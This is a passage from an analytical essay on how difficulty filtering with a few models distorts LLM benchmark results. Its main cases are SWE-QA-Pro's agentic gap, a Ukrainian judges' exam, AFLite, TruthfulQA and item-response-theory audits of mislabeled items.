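| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 37.1 | 0.5 | 25.3 |
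| GPT-5.6 | 44.3 | 17.1 | 35.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0 | 17.5 | 34.1 |
| Nova Pro | 34.8 | 9.4 | 26.6 |

All gaps are in percentage points. Seeing the question added almost nothing to Haiku's score on the deleted questions, because Haiku already got 80% of them right from the options alone. Its gap on the retained questions is nearly one and a half times its gap on the whole exam.

The gap also widened by 8 or 9 points for the other three models. These models took no part in the filtering, so luck in their own screening runs can't explain the change. Haiku could answer some questions from the options, and the other models could often do the same for most of them, so deleting those questions changed the mix for every model. Using separate filter models is therefore not enough to measure the gap for the whole pool.

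These estimates are fairly rough because the scores with the question come from samples of 400 retained and 200 deleted questions, which gives Haiku's figure for the whole exam a margin of error of about 4 points. The method seems to work reasonably well, since applying the same weights to Haiku's scores without the question gives 39.6%, close to the 38.3% it averaged during the screening.

### Whether the larger gap is an error

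Builders who filter can reply that they want the larger gap. Lyu and colleagues say that on earlier tests of this kind, the gap between models that explored the repository and models that saw no code was often "marginal". If a test is meant to find which agents explore code well, questions that need no exploration dilute the result. On this view, 50 points is the correct gap for the remaining questions and would be wrong only if applied to all questions.

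Measuring the agentic gap only on questions a model fails to answer directly is reasonable, just as it would be reasonable to test new glasses only on people who see poorly without them. The average improvement would be real for those people, but it would overstate the benefit for the public. It would also be too large for the people tested if a single careless eye test had both selected them and supplied their "before" score.

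So the reply works only if the direct score comes from fresh runs. In the example with two kinds of item, the retained set's true gap is 34 points, but reusing the screening run gives an estimate of 66, which is wrong for both the narrower population and the wider one.

Lyu and colleagues write that their filter keeps questions that "genuinely require repository exploration", which claims more than the filter can show. A model that fails a question without the repository may also fail it with the repository, as the agent did on half of the retained items in the 100-item example.

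Keeping only the items that the agent passed and the direct run failed wouldn't solve this, because the gap on those runs would be 100 points by construction. It would be better to choose questions by their content. For example, a reviewer could keep a question only if its answer depends on a detail that appears only in the repository. This rule doesn't use either of the scores being compared, so it can't create a gap through luck.

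Many readers will want to know about the wider population of questions. If a company's developers ask questions like the original 100, giving its assistant access to the code would produce 25 more correct answers per 100 questions, but the company would expect 50 more if it relied on the filtered result.

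## What the gap on SWE-QA-Pro shows

Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap of 12.98 points on SWE-QA-Pro was measured on questions that the model helped to select. Lyu and colleagues haven't published how many questions they deleted or how agents did on them, so outsiders can't work out how much the selection added to the gap. Their other results still give some information about both the filter and the agents.

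### How the test was built

Lyu and colleagues started with 1,687,638 issues (bug reports and requests that people post on a software project's page) from 3,468 repositories. They turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the texts into 10 groups and then 50 smaller ones. GPT-4.1 named the groups, and people merged the ones that overlapped, which left 48 topics, such as command-line arguments or file permissions.

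They wanted this spread because earlier tests were lopsided. By their classification, *SWE-QA* has no questions at all on 14 of the 48 topics, while a single topic accounts for 15% of its questions. (This is the older benchmark of that name, not the multiple-choice one.)

Next they picked 26 less-known repositories that together cover every topic. However, the list includes the image library Pillow and the plotting library seaborn, which many Python programmers use, and three of the 26 (sphinx, sqlfluff and xarray) are also in SWE-QA.

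Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote each new question and its answer after receiving 20 real issues from the same topic and repository and exploring the code. It was instructed to aim for a difficulty of 2 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 6 and to avoid trivial questions. The candidate pool therefore leaned toward hard questions before any filtering.

Claude Code then wrote a fuller reference answer to each question, citing files and line numbers. Human annotators explored the code themselves, wrote their own answers and used them to correct Claude Code's. One question about web3.py, a library for the Ethereum blockchain, asks where the code produces an error about a socket path being too long. Claude Code correctly answered that the operating system raises this error, but one of its citations pointed to lines that handle a different kind of error. The annotators fixed the line numbers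 and left almost all of the wording alone.

The finished test has 260 questions, of which 77 ask "where", 67 "how", 65 "why" and 51 "what".

### A filter that ranks questions against each other

To find the easy questions, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer every question directly. A judge marked the answers against Claude Code's references, and they averaged each model's total over several runs. They then standardized the totals, since some models get higher marks than others in general. If s is a model's average total on a question, μ is its mean over all the questions and σ is its standard deviation, then:

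z = (s − μ) / σ

difficulty = −(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3

Suppose the three models score 34, 36 and 30 on a question, their means are 30, 32 and 28, and each has a standard deviation of 4. The z-scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the difficulty is about −0.83. The question is easy for the pool, and the filter might delete it.

The difficulties always average zero. If all three models had scored 10 marks higher on every question, no difficulty would change. Even if the models had answered every question badly, the filter would still delete some as "easy". The formula only identifies questions that the three models answered better than the rest, which is not enough to support Lyu and colleagues' description of the deleted questions as "solvable by direct-answer baselines".

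Averaging over models can also keep a question that Claude can answer well from memory if GPT-4o and Gemini can't. If one model answers a question very well (z = 1.5) and the other two do badly (z = −1 each), the question's difficulty is 0.17, slightly above average.

An absolute cut-off on the marks would settle what "solvable" means, and Lyu and colleagues seem to describe one in their introduction, where they compare a direct answer with a tool-using run and discard the question if the direct answer scores highly. But their detailed account uses only the direct answers and gives no cut-off for the difficulty score. They also don't say how many questions were in the pool, how many they deleted, or how large the gap was before filtering. Their appendices contain the prompts, the number of questions on each topic and the scores for each repository, but these figures are missing both there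 and on the GitHub page where they released their evaluation code in May 2026.

Lyu and colleagues may not have applied one difficulty cut-off to the whole pool. They also selected for coverage and kept 4 to 9 questions on each topic, so a fairly easy question could have been kept if its topic had few candidates.

These omissions matter a lot for interpreting the published 13-point gap. Suppose Claude's gap on the deleted questions was 5 points. The gap for the whole pool would then be about 12 points if the filter deleted a tenth of the questions, 9 if it deleted half, and 7 if it deleted three-quarters.

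### Scores for nine models

Lyu and colleagues tested nine models that they hadn't trained themselves. Totals run from 5 to 50:

| Model | Direct | Agentic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (filter model) | 25.48 | 39.46 | 13.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (filter model) | 27.69 | 40.67 | 12.98 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 25.44 | 37.30 | 11.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.55 | 38.69 | 11.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.74 | 38.47 | 9.73 |
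| GPT-4o (filter model) | 26.58 | 33.08 | 6.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.91 | 32.08 | 4.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.61 | 30.03 | 3.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.32 | 23.73 | −0.59 |

Claude's direct answers are much worse than their total of 27.69 out of 50 suggests. That total includes 8.65 for relevance and 8.12 for clarity, but only 3.34 out of 10 for correctness and 2.74 for completeness. The judge's instructions reserve a correctness score of 2 or 3 for answers with many errors. Most of the gap between Claude's scores with and without tools is in substance, since tools add 4.00 points on correctness, 4.62 on completeness and 3.22 on reasoning, but only 1.14 on relevance and clarity together.

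For Llama, the total is misleading in the other direction. Its answers became slightly more correct and complete with tools, but they lost 1.88 points on relevance and clarity, which made the gap negative.

The direct scores lie within 4.4 points of each other, while the agentic scores span 17 points. Most of the variation in the gap therefore reflects how well each model uses the tools. Lyu and colleagues' training experiment supports this. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,464 other questions from the same pipeline, first on examples of tool use and then with reinforcement learning, in which a second model rewarded good answers. Its gap grew from 3.42 to 11.05 points on the same test questions. About two-thirds of the increase came from a higher agentic score and the rest from a lower direct score.

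### No clear penalty for the filter models

The three models used in the filter have larger gaps than the other six, averaging 11.2 points compared with 6.6. Nearly all of the difference comes from the agentic scores, where two of the filter models are the best agents in the group. The filter models' direct scores average 26.6, almost the same as the others' 26.8. We would expect unusually low direct scores if the filter had mainly kept questions that these three models get wrong for reasons peculiar to them.

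The results for individual models don't fit the idea of a penalty very well either. GPT-4o was used to filter the questions, yet its gap is smaller than those of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Devstral, which weren't. Gemini seems to fit better, since it scores 3.3 points below GPT-4.1 when answering directly and a point above it as an agent. But Devstral has almost the same direct score as Gemini, even though it wasn't used in the filtering.

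A penalty could still exist. Claude and Gemini are strong models and might have been well ahead of Qwen3-8B on the unfiltered questions. If so, a tie afterward would mean that they had lost more. The marks are also close together near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for a penalty to show. Direct answers average between 2.34 and 3.42 for correctness across all nine models, and the lowest possible mark is 1.

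Sampling error also makes small differences hard to interpret. If a model's gap had a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the average gap over 260 questions would have a standard error of about 0.6, so the one-point difference between Gemini's gap and Claude's could easily be due to chance.

Even without a special penalty, the filter could have widened the gap for every model, as happened with Ovcharov's exam questions.

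### The unfiltered SWE-QA

*SWE-QA*, the obvious comparison, has no difficulty filter. It collected 77,100 issues from 11 popular repositories and used a language model to extract 127,415 questions from them. It sorted these into 12 kinds, such as why developers chose a design or where the code defines a name, and created templates for each kind. A program then mapped how the classes and functions in each repository connect, and a language model used the map to turn the templates into specific questions. A model also drafted the answers from retrieved code, and experienced developers revised them. The first version, from 2025, had 576 questions. The April 2026 version has 720, with 48 for nearly all of its 15 repositories.

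Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests. On the 2026 version of SWE-QA, it scored 54.71 out of 100 when answering directly and 65.63 with OpenHands, a widely used open-source agent. That is a gap of 10.92 points. Doubling its SWE-QA-Pro scores to put them on the same scale gives a gap of 28. GPT-4o took SWE-QA-Pro and the 2025 version of SWE-QA, which had its own agent:

| Model and test | Direct (of 100) | Agentic (of 100) | Gap |
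|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-QA (2026) | 54.7 | 65.6 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-QA-Pro | 51.0 | 78.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, SWE-QA (2025) | 72.2 | 79.1 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, SWE-QA-Pro | 53.2 | 66.2 | 13.0 |

Judging by Gemini's scores, the filter alone doesn't seem to explain the wider gaps between direct and agentic scores on SWE-QA-Pro. Filtering usually lowers both scores, but Gemini's agentic score is 13 points higher on SWE-QA-Pro, while its direct score is only 4 points lower. Something other than the filter must have raised the agentic score. More generous marking may have raised both scores before the filter lowered the direct score, but these scores aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

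GPT-4o's results are closer to what a filter would produce, because both scores are lower on SWE-QA-Pro and the direct score falls further. GPT-5 judged the answers in both cases, but Lyu and colleagues gave it stricter instructions, which could also lower both scores.

Several things differ between the tests that Gemini took:

| | SWE-QA (2026) | SWE-QA-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 15, mostly famous | 26, mostly less known |
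| Source of questions | Templates and a map of the code | Issues on 48 topics |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Marks for each of five qualities | 1 to 20 | 1 to 10 |
| File and line references required | No | Yes |
| Agent | OpenHands, up to 10 turns | Lyu and colleagues' own, up to 25 turns |
| Difficulty filter | No | Yes |

The requirement for file and line references probably favors agents. A model answering directly can't look up line numbers, so the judge may mark its answer down for omitting them even when the explanation is right. Lyu and colleagues don't report how the scores would change without this requirement.

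It's harder to say which judge is stricter. GPT-5 had to reserve marks above 7 out of 10 for clearly strong answers. In the 2026 version of SWE-QA, the judge had to reserve 16 to 20 for nearly perfect answers and choose the lower range when in doubt, which could lower a good agent's score.

### How far the gap moves on the same questions

Other results on SWE-QA show that the gap can change a great deal with the judge and the agent, even when the questions stay the same. *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SWE-QA, reran SWE-QA's 720 questions with 15 turns instead of 10 and averaged the marks of three judges. GPT-5.1's gap with OpenHands was 12.2 points, compared with 9.4 in the original results. With the paper's own agent, which explores several paths through the code and returns to the most promising ones, the gap was 18.1.

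When three software engineers marked GPT-5.1's answers for *SWE-QA*, the gap with OpenHands was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 when the judge marked them. The engineers ranked the methods in much the same order as the judge, so the judge may be good enough for ranking methods but unreliable for measuring the size of the gap between them.

The amount of exploration may matter even more. Peng and colleagues varied how many steps their agent could explore with a large Qwen model, which scored 51.3 when it answered directly:

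| Maximum steps | Agentic score (of 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 64.4 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 65.3 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 65.2 | 13.8 |

An evaluator who stopped the agent after five steps would conclude that tools hardly help on these questions, but allowing 20 steps would show nearly four times the benefit. The 2025 version of SWE-QA allowed only five rounds, which may partly explain why GPT-4o gained so little from its tools there.

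The choice of agent can have a similar effect. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) gave the same 720 questions to two kinds of agent. One searched a prebuilt index of the code, and the other handed the searching to a second agent that reported back. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9 with the first and 57.2 with the second, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2 and 58.3. They didn't test direct answering, but a model's direct score doesn't depend on the agent, so the gap would have differed by 6.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.9 for Gemini 3 Flash.

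Differences of this size could explain much of the 17 points by which Gemini's gap is larger on SWE-QA-Pro. They may not explain all of it, since the largest gap in Peng and colleagues' main results was 18.3 points, well short of 28. The filter probably contributed, and the choice of repositories may have too, but we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

It also doesn't support the view that gaps on earlier tests were usually "marginal". On the unfiltered questions in the 2025 version of *SWE-QA*, four of the six models gained only 2 to 3.5 points out of 50 from the agent, but the strong agents gained substantially more, with 8.3 points for DeepSeek V3 and 9.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude reached 47.8, so the 50-point maximum may have limited its gain.

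### Whether the gap confirms the need for exploration

Lyu and colleagues say in their abstract that the gap confirms "the necessity of agentic codebase exploration", and they kept this claim in the version published at a language-processing conference in July 2026. They also take the gap as evidence that the filter was effective. These claims differ from an estimate of how much agents add, and the evidence for each is different.

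The three filter models' low direct scores are weak evidence that the filter worked, because it selected questions on which those models scored low. The six other models also do badly without the repository, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that the questions are hard for models in general.

The agentic scores are better evidence, because the filter didn't select for them. Claude averages 7.34 for correctness with the repository open, so most of the retained questions must be answerable, and the human revision seems to have worked. This shows that the questions are good, but not that the filter improved them. Code-QA-Bench also has a large gap, even though Zhang and colleagues didn't filter its questions by difficulty.

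The claim about exploration has another problem, which Code-QA-Bench shares: the gap doesn't separate exploring the code from simply seeing it. Results on SWE-QA suggest that seeing the code is a large part of it. Peng and colleagues included a condition in which a search program finds the ten most relevant functions or classes and adds them to the question, and the model answers without exploring. The gains over direct answering, out of 100, were:

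| Model | Retrieved code only | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.6 | 14.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 5.3 | 13.4 |

For GPT-5.1 and the Qwen model, retrieval alone gave almost nine-tenths of the agent's benefit. For the other two models it gave half or less, so how much exploration adds depends on the model. SWE-QA-Pro's questions might need more exploration than these. Lyu and colleagues say they filter out questions that retrieval can solve, but their filter didn't use a retrieval system, and they don't report testing one on the finished set.

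The 12.98-point gap is a reasonable estimate of what agents add for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these 260 questions, with this agent and this judge. It is probably too high for the pool the questions came from. It could be even further off for the questions developers ask every day, because Claude Code had instructions to avoid easy ones.

### The missing experiment

Lyu and colleagues could settle most of this by testing some of the questions they deleted:

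1. Publish the size of the pool, the number of questions deleted and the rule for deleting them.
2. Draw 260 deleted questions at random, and have annotators revise their reference answers in the same way as for the retained ones. Otherwise a difference in the gap might only reflect worse references.
3. Run all nine models on the deleted and retained questions, directly and as agents, with new answers, the same judge and the same limit of 25 turns.
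4. Report the gap for each set with a margin of error, then weight the two by their shares of the pool to get the gap before filtering.
5. Add a condition in which the model sees retrieved code but can't explore, and mark a sample of answers with the file and line references removed from both the answer and the reference.

If the deleted questions had high direct scores and a gap near zero, that would be strong evidence that the filter removed questions that didn't need the repository. If their gap was close to 13 points, the filter made little difference to the gap, and the published figure is a fair estimate for the whole pool. A result in between seems most likely, and it would show how much the published figure overstates the gap for the whole pool.

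Running the deleted questions under the two main conditions would take 4,680 answers, with each answer marked three times. That isn't trivial, but a smaller version with Claude, Gemini and two models that weren't used in the filter would need fewer than half as many answers. The released code already runs both conditions.

Outside researchers could run a rougher version without the deleted questions. Three repositories appear in both tests, and SWE-QA has 48 unfiltered questions about each. Researchers could give one agent those 144 questions and SWE-QA-Pro's questions about the same repositories, then score all the answers with one judge. This would remove most of the differences in the comparison. The questions would still come from different pipelines, and SWE-QA-Pro has only about ten per repository, so the test could detect a large difference in the gap but not a small one.

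## Whether a filter built on some models holds for others

Builders usually want a filtered test to work for every model, including future ones, but they choose the items using the answers of only a few. On SWE-QA-Pro, the six models that took no part in the filtering also did badly without the repository, which is some evidence that the filter holds for other models. However, none of the six was a better agent than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the filter models, so the result doesn't show how a stronger model would do. Other researchers have tested more directly whether filters carry over, by changing the filter model or by giving the retained items to models of very different ability.

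### Eighteen filters on four datasets

The main controlled experiment dates from 2021, when language models were much weaker. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues applied AFLite, which deletes items whose labels a simple classifier can predict from a model's representation of them. They used two datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered each dataset 18 times, using representations from a different language model each time, and tested all 18 models on every filtered version.

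AFLite's classifiers were trained only on training items, then used to delete test items. Each language model was also trained separately for its two roles. To supply representations to the classifiers, it was trained on a small part of the training data (a tenth for MNLI), and to take the test, it was trained on nearly all of it. Chance effects in the filtering run therefore couldn't carry over to a model's test score, although errors that recur across training runs could.

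Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter models got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, so a filter built on a weak model keeps items that break those rules.

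The difficulty carried over from one model to another, but the ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter model, even excluding each model's result on the version it had filtered. The changes were largest on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense tests, strong models still tended to rank above weak ones.

Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for this instability, which is that scores near chance are noisy. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbors in the ranking were only about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and random error could reorder much of the list. The filter may simply have made the test too hard for these models, without being biased toward any of them, but the ranking would still be unreliable.

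When each model took the version of the test it had filtered, nearly every model fell in the ranking, most by several places, and none rose. Noise can't explain this, because it should have raised some of the lower-ranked models. Each model was trained separately to filter the test and to take it, so the likely cause is errors that come from its original training and persist through both.

The same thing seems to happen when people write items to fool a particular model. ANLI, another set of sentence pairs, used RoBERTa-Large as the target in two of its three rounds. On the items from those rounds, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance, while most other models scored about at chance. Phang and colleagues had only two target models to examine, so they don't draw strong conclusions from this.

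### The filter model's own penalty

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives a rough measure of how much filtering questions against a single model penalizes that model. It contains 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 model, deleted those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model.

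Lin and colleagues report an average truth score for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones, so the score on the filtered ones follows by subtraction:

| Model | Unfiltered (of 100) | Filtered (of 100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, same prompt as in the filtering | 28.4 | 14.4 | −14.0 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt asking for care | 59.5 | 57.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 25.8 | 21.7 | −4.1 |
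| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.6 | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-3 350M | 37.8 | 28.8 | −9.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.7 | 23.8 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.8 | 28.9 | −0.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 37.5 | 39.6 | +2.1 |

The filter model lost the most, but the smallest GPT-3 model, which wasn't used in the filtering, still lost 9 points. Some of these differences may come from how the researchers wrote the two groups of questions, which aren't random halves of one pool. The loss also depends on the prompt. When the prompt told it to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the filter model lost less than 2 points, partly because declining to answer counts as truthful.

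The filter may have affected one of the paper's comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that larger models were generally less truthful. On all the questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 20.9 and the next largest 23.6, but on the 380 unfiltered questions the largest scored higher, at 28.4 against 25.8. With that many questions, the 2.6-point difference could easily be chance. The general trend doesn't depend on the filter, since it also appears on the unfiltered questions among the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, whose scores fell from 38.4 for the smallest to 28.7 for the largest.

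A filter can also favor the models it was built on. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. It includes only requests that at least two of five filter models refused, which could make those models and their relatives look safer than they are. Fifteen models from the same families as the filter models averaged about 7.3 out of 10 for safety, compared with 6.2 for three models from other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.30), and it came from the Claude and GPT models. The other eight of the fifteen averaged 6.0.

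Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT score well because they really are safer. This is plausible, but three comparison models are too few to rule out a bias, and the published confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11. Testing the same models on a sample of the requests the filter discarded would be more informative.

### Models stronger than the filter

A filter is most likely to fail with models much stronger than the one it was built on. Ovcharov tested this on the Ukrainian exam for judges, after deleting questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. When shown only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

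The options are complete legal statements, so a model that knows the law could spot the right answer without seeing the question. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is to perform minor everyday transactions. A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the law's wording.

But a score above 25% doesn't always mean that a model has recognized anything. The correct answer is option A for 29% of the retained questions, so a model that nearly always picks A will beat 25% without reading the options. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model's habits alone would earn:

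habit score = Σ qⱼ × gⱼ

Here qⱼ is the share of the model's answers in position j, and gⱼ is the share of questions whose correct answer is in that position. Subtracting the habit score from the actual score gives the excess:

| Model | Score without the question (%) | Habit score (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
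| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

Llama picks A 92% of the time, which explains almost all of its score. Of the 18 models not used in the filtering, only the top four in this table scored well above their habit score. The other 14 were all within 3.1 points of theirs.

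Another check doesn't depend on where the correct answers happen to be. Ovcharov took 400 retained questions and put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its score for each position is how often it picks that position, so the four scores must average 25%. Sonnet very strongly preferred the last position to the first, scoring 65.0% when the correct answer came last and 12.2% when it came first. But its four scores averaged about 36%, and GPT-5.6's averaged about 50%, so both models were using the content of the options.

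Memorization doesn't seem to be the explanation, although the questions and answers have been public since July 2024. When Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to supply it, they gave nearly the exact wording for 8.6% and 6.4% of the questions tested. They were no better at answering those questions from the options alone than they were at answering the others. Ovcharov didn't run this check on GPT-5.6.

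The filter helped, but much less with the strongest model. Combining Ovcharov's scores on the retained and deleted questions suggests that, without seeing the question, GPT-5.6 would score about 60% on the whole exam, Sonnet 4.6 about 45% and Nova Pro about 37%. The corresponding scores on the retained questions were 51.5%, 32.0% and 23.2%. The filter therefore removed about a quarter of GPT-5.6's advantage over guessing, about two-thirds of Sonnet's and all of Nova Pro's.

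These results come from one exam and one fairly small filter model, and a stronger filter model would have caught more of the questions. Ovcharov conjectures that filters built on today's models won't hold for later ones. Running a newer model such as GPT-5.6 on SWE-QA-Pro without the repository would show whether that benchmark's filter still holds.

### Wrong keys and ambiguous items

A filter keeps the items that models fail, and models usually fail an item when its answer key is wrong. Suppose 30 items in a pool of 1,000 have wrong keys. If the filter keeps 30% of the sound items and 90% of the faulty ones, it retains 291 sound items and 27 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 8.5%. If a stronger filter model kept only 10% of the sound items and the same 27 faulty ones, the faulty share would rise to about 22%.

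Faulty items shrink the measured agentic gap, whereas selecting items that models failed when answering directly inflates it. A model will usually fail an item with a wrong answer key whether or not it has tools, so the item adds about zero to the gap. In the example with 8.5% faulty items, a gap of 30 points on the sound items would fall to about 27.5 points on the whole retained set.

Phang and colleagues found signs of this concentration in SNLI and MNLI. Five people had labeled each test pair, and the datasets' builders accepted a pair if at least three agreed. The items that AFLite deleted in its first round had very high agreement, whichever model supplied the representations. Agreement was lower among the retained items and fell further as the filter models got stronger. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these items are difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabeled. They suggest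 that low-agreement items could still be useful if models had to predict how people's answers divide rather than the majority label.

Recent expert tests have similar problems. Phan and colleagues screened questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* with models and had experts review them, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. That paper's reviewers chose questions that need several steps of physical reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the test.

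In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, 17 groups that included domain experts reviewed 40 questions in one shuffled list. Half were the questions that the fewest models had answered correctly (at most 3 of 21), and half were questions that every model had answered correctly. The reviewers found possible faults in many of the hardest questions. Filtering for difficulty therefore means choosing from the questions where these faults are most common.

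### How item response theory finds suspect labels

Models fail both hard items and faulty ones, so difficulty alone can't separate the two. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks instead at which models fail. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a hard but sound item, but they may do worse on an item with a wrong answer key, because they are more likely to give the true answer.

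They used responses from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, with the four-parameter version of item response theory:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key, and d is the value that P approaches for a very strong model. The method works like this:

1. Remove items on which all the models gave the same answer, since these can't show how the answers change with ability.
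2. Estimate each model's ability from items whose results broadly agree with the overall ranking, then keep those abilities fixed.
3. Fit each item's curve with d set to 1, so that stronger models are more likely to match the key.
4. Fit it again with d set to 0. The formula becomes P = c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), so stronger models are less likely to match the key.
5. Compare how well the two curves explain the answers. If the falling curve fits better, flag the item.

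One flagged item asks about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked correct is that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Other errors came from automatic labeling rules or from older datasets that benchmark builders copied without checking. Some items had no single best answer.

The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of them were mislabeled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it judged that 95% of those with a clear answer had wrong labels. But GPT-5.4 read the opinions of several strong models before judging, so the method and the check could make the same mistakes. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the results, but that wouldn't reveal an error that many strong models share.

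A much simpler method, which ranks items by how often the ten most able models disagreed with the answer key, did nearly as well, and 91.5% of its top 200 items had wrong labels. The full method also needs many models. Of its 100 most suspicious items, 98% had wrong labels when it used all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. A builder who has answers from only three or four filter models probably can't use the full method reliably.

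Land and Bikel recommend using the flags to choose items for human review, since a sound item with a correct answer key can also have a falling curve. If strong models agree on an attractive wrong answer and weak models guess, the strong models will do worse than the weak ones. Some TruthfulQA questions are meant to have this effect, because a larger model may have learned a popular misconception more thoroughly.

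### Hard for models or just bad

People's answers can help with this problem, because a question that only models fail is probably sound. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turn this idea into a measure called AdvScore. They fit the two-parameter model to the answers of people and AI models together, then calculate a score for each question:

μ = P(skilled person) − P(skilled model)

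AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

The two probabilities use the average ability of people and models who are above average for their own group. κ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. δ measures how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people and is meant to lower the score of ambiguous questions.

If a question has a wrong answer key, skilled people will usually fail it too, so μ will be near zero. μ should also be near zero for the ambiguous question "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the US state or the country. In the two-parameter model, such a question would have very low discrimination, so everyone would have about the same estimated chance of answering correctly. δ would then also be close to zero and do little to detect this kind of ambiguity. Most of the filtering seems to come from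 comparing people with models.

AdvQA had the highest average AdvScore of the four datasets that Sung and colleagues compared, at 0.31, followed by TrickMe at 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores, which means skilled models did better on them than skilled people. AdvQA's lead is weak evidence for the measure, because Sung and colleagues built that dataset and rewarded its writers for high AdvScores.

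This method needs many people to answer the questions, and it identifies sound questions only if people do better on them than models. Few people can answer the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, so a sound question there could get a score near zero.

### Using several filter models, human review and renewal

People who filter can reply that these problems come from filtering badly. Using several filter models should make the retained set depend less on any one model's particular errors. Phang and colleagues think this might reduce the penalty on the filter model, but it would cost more and wouldn't remove the low-agreement items, which remained with every filter model they tried. In SWE-QA-Pro, the three filter models showed no clear penalty, but this is only weak evidence that using several models helps, because nobody compared the three-model filter with a single-model one.

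Ovcharov also recommends using filter models from several developers, and accepts that fewer items would remain. The loss could be large. Deleting every retained exam item that GPT-5.6 answered correctly without seeing the question would leave about 3,900 of the original 11,990. GPT-5.6 would then probably score far below 25% on the remaining items, so the test would be biased against it as it is now against Haiku.

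The rule for combining the models' results also matters. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which collects difficult mathematics questions, accepts a question if at most three of five current models answer it correctly. This rule should penalize the filter models less than a rule that rejects a question after a single correct answer, but it would keep a question that three of the models can answer by a shortcut. The benchmark reduces the risk of bad items by asking contributors to avoid questions that models fail only because of a trivial misreading, such as taking a variable called π for the number.

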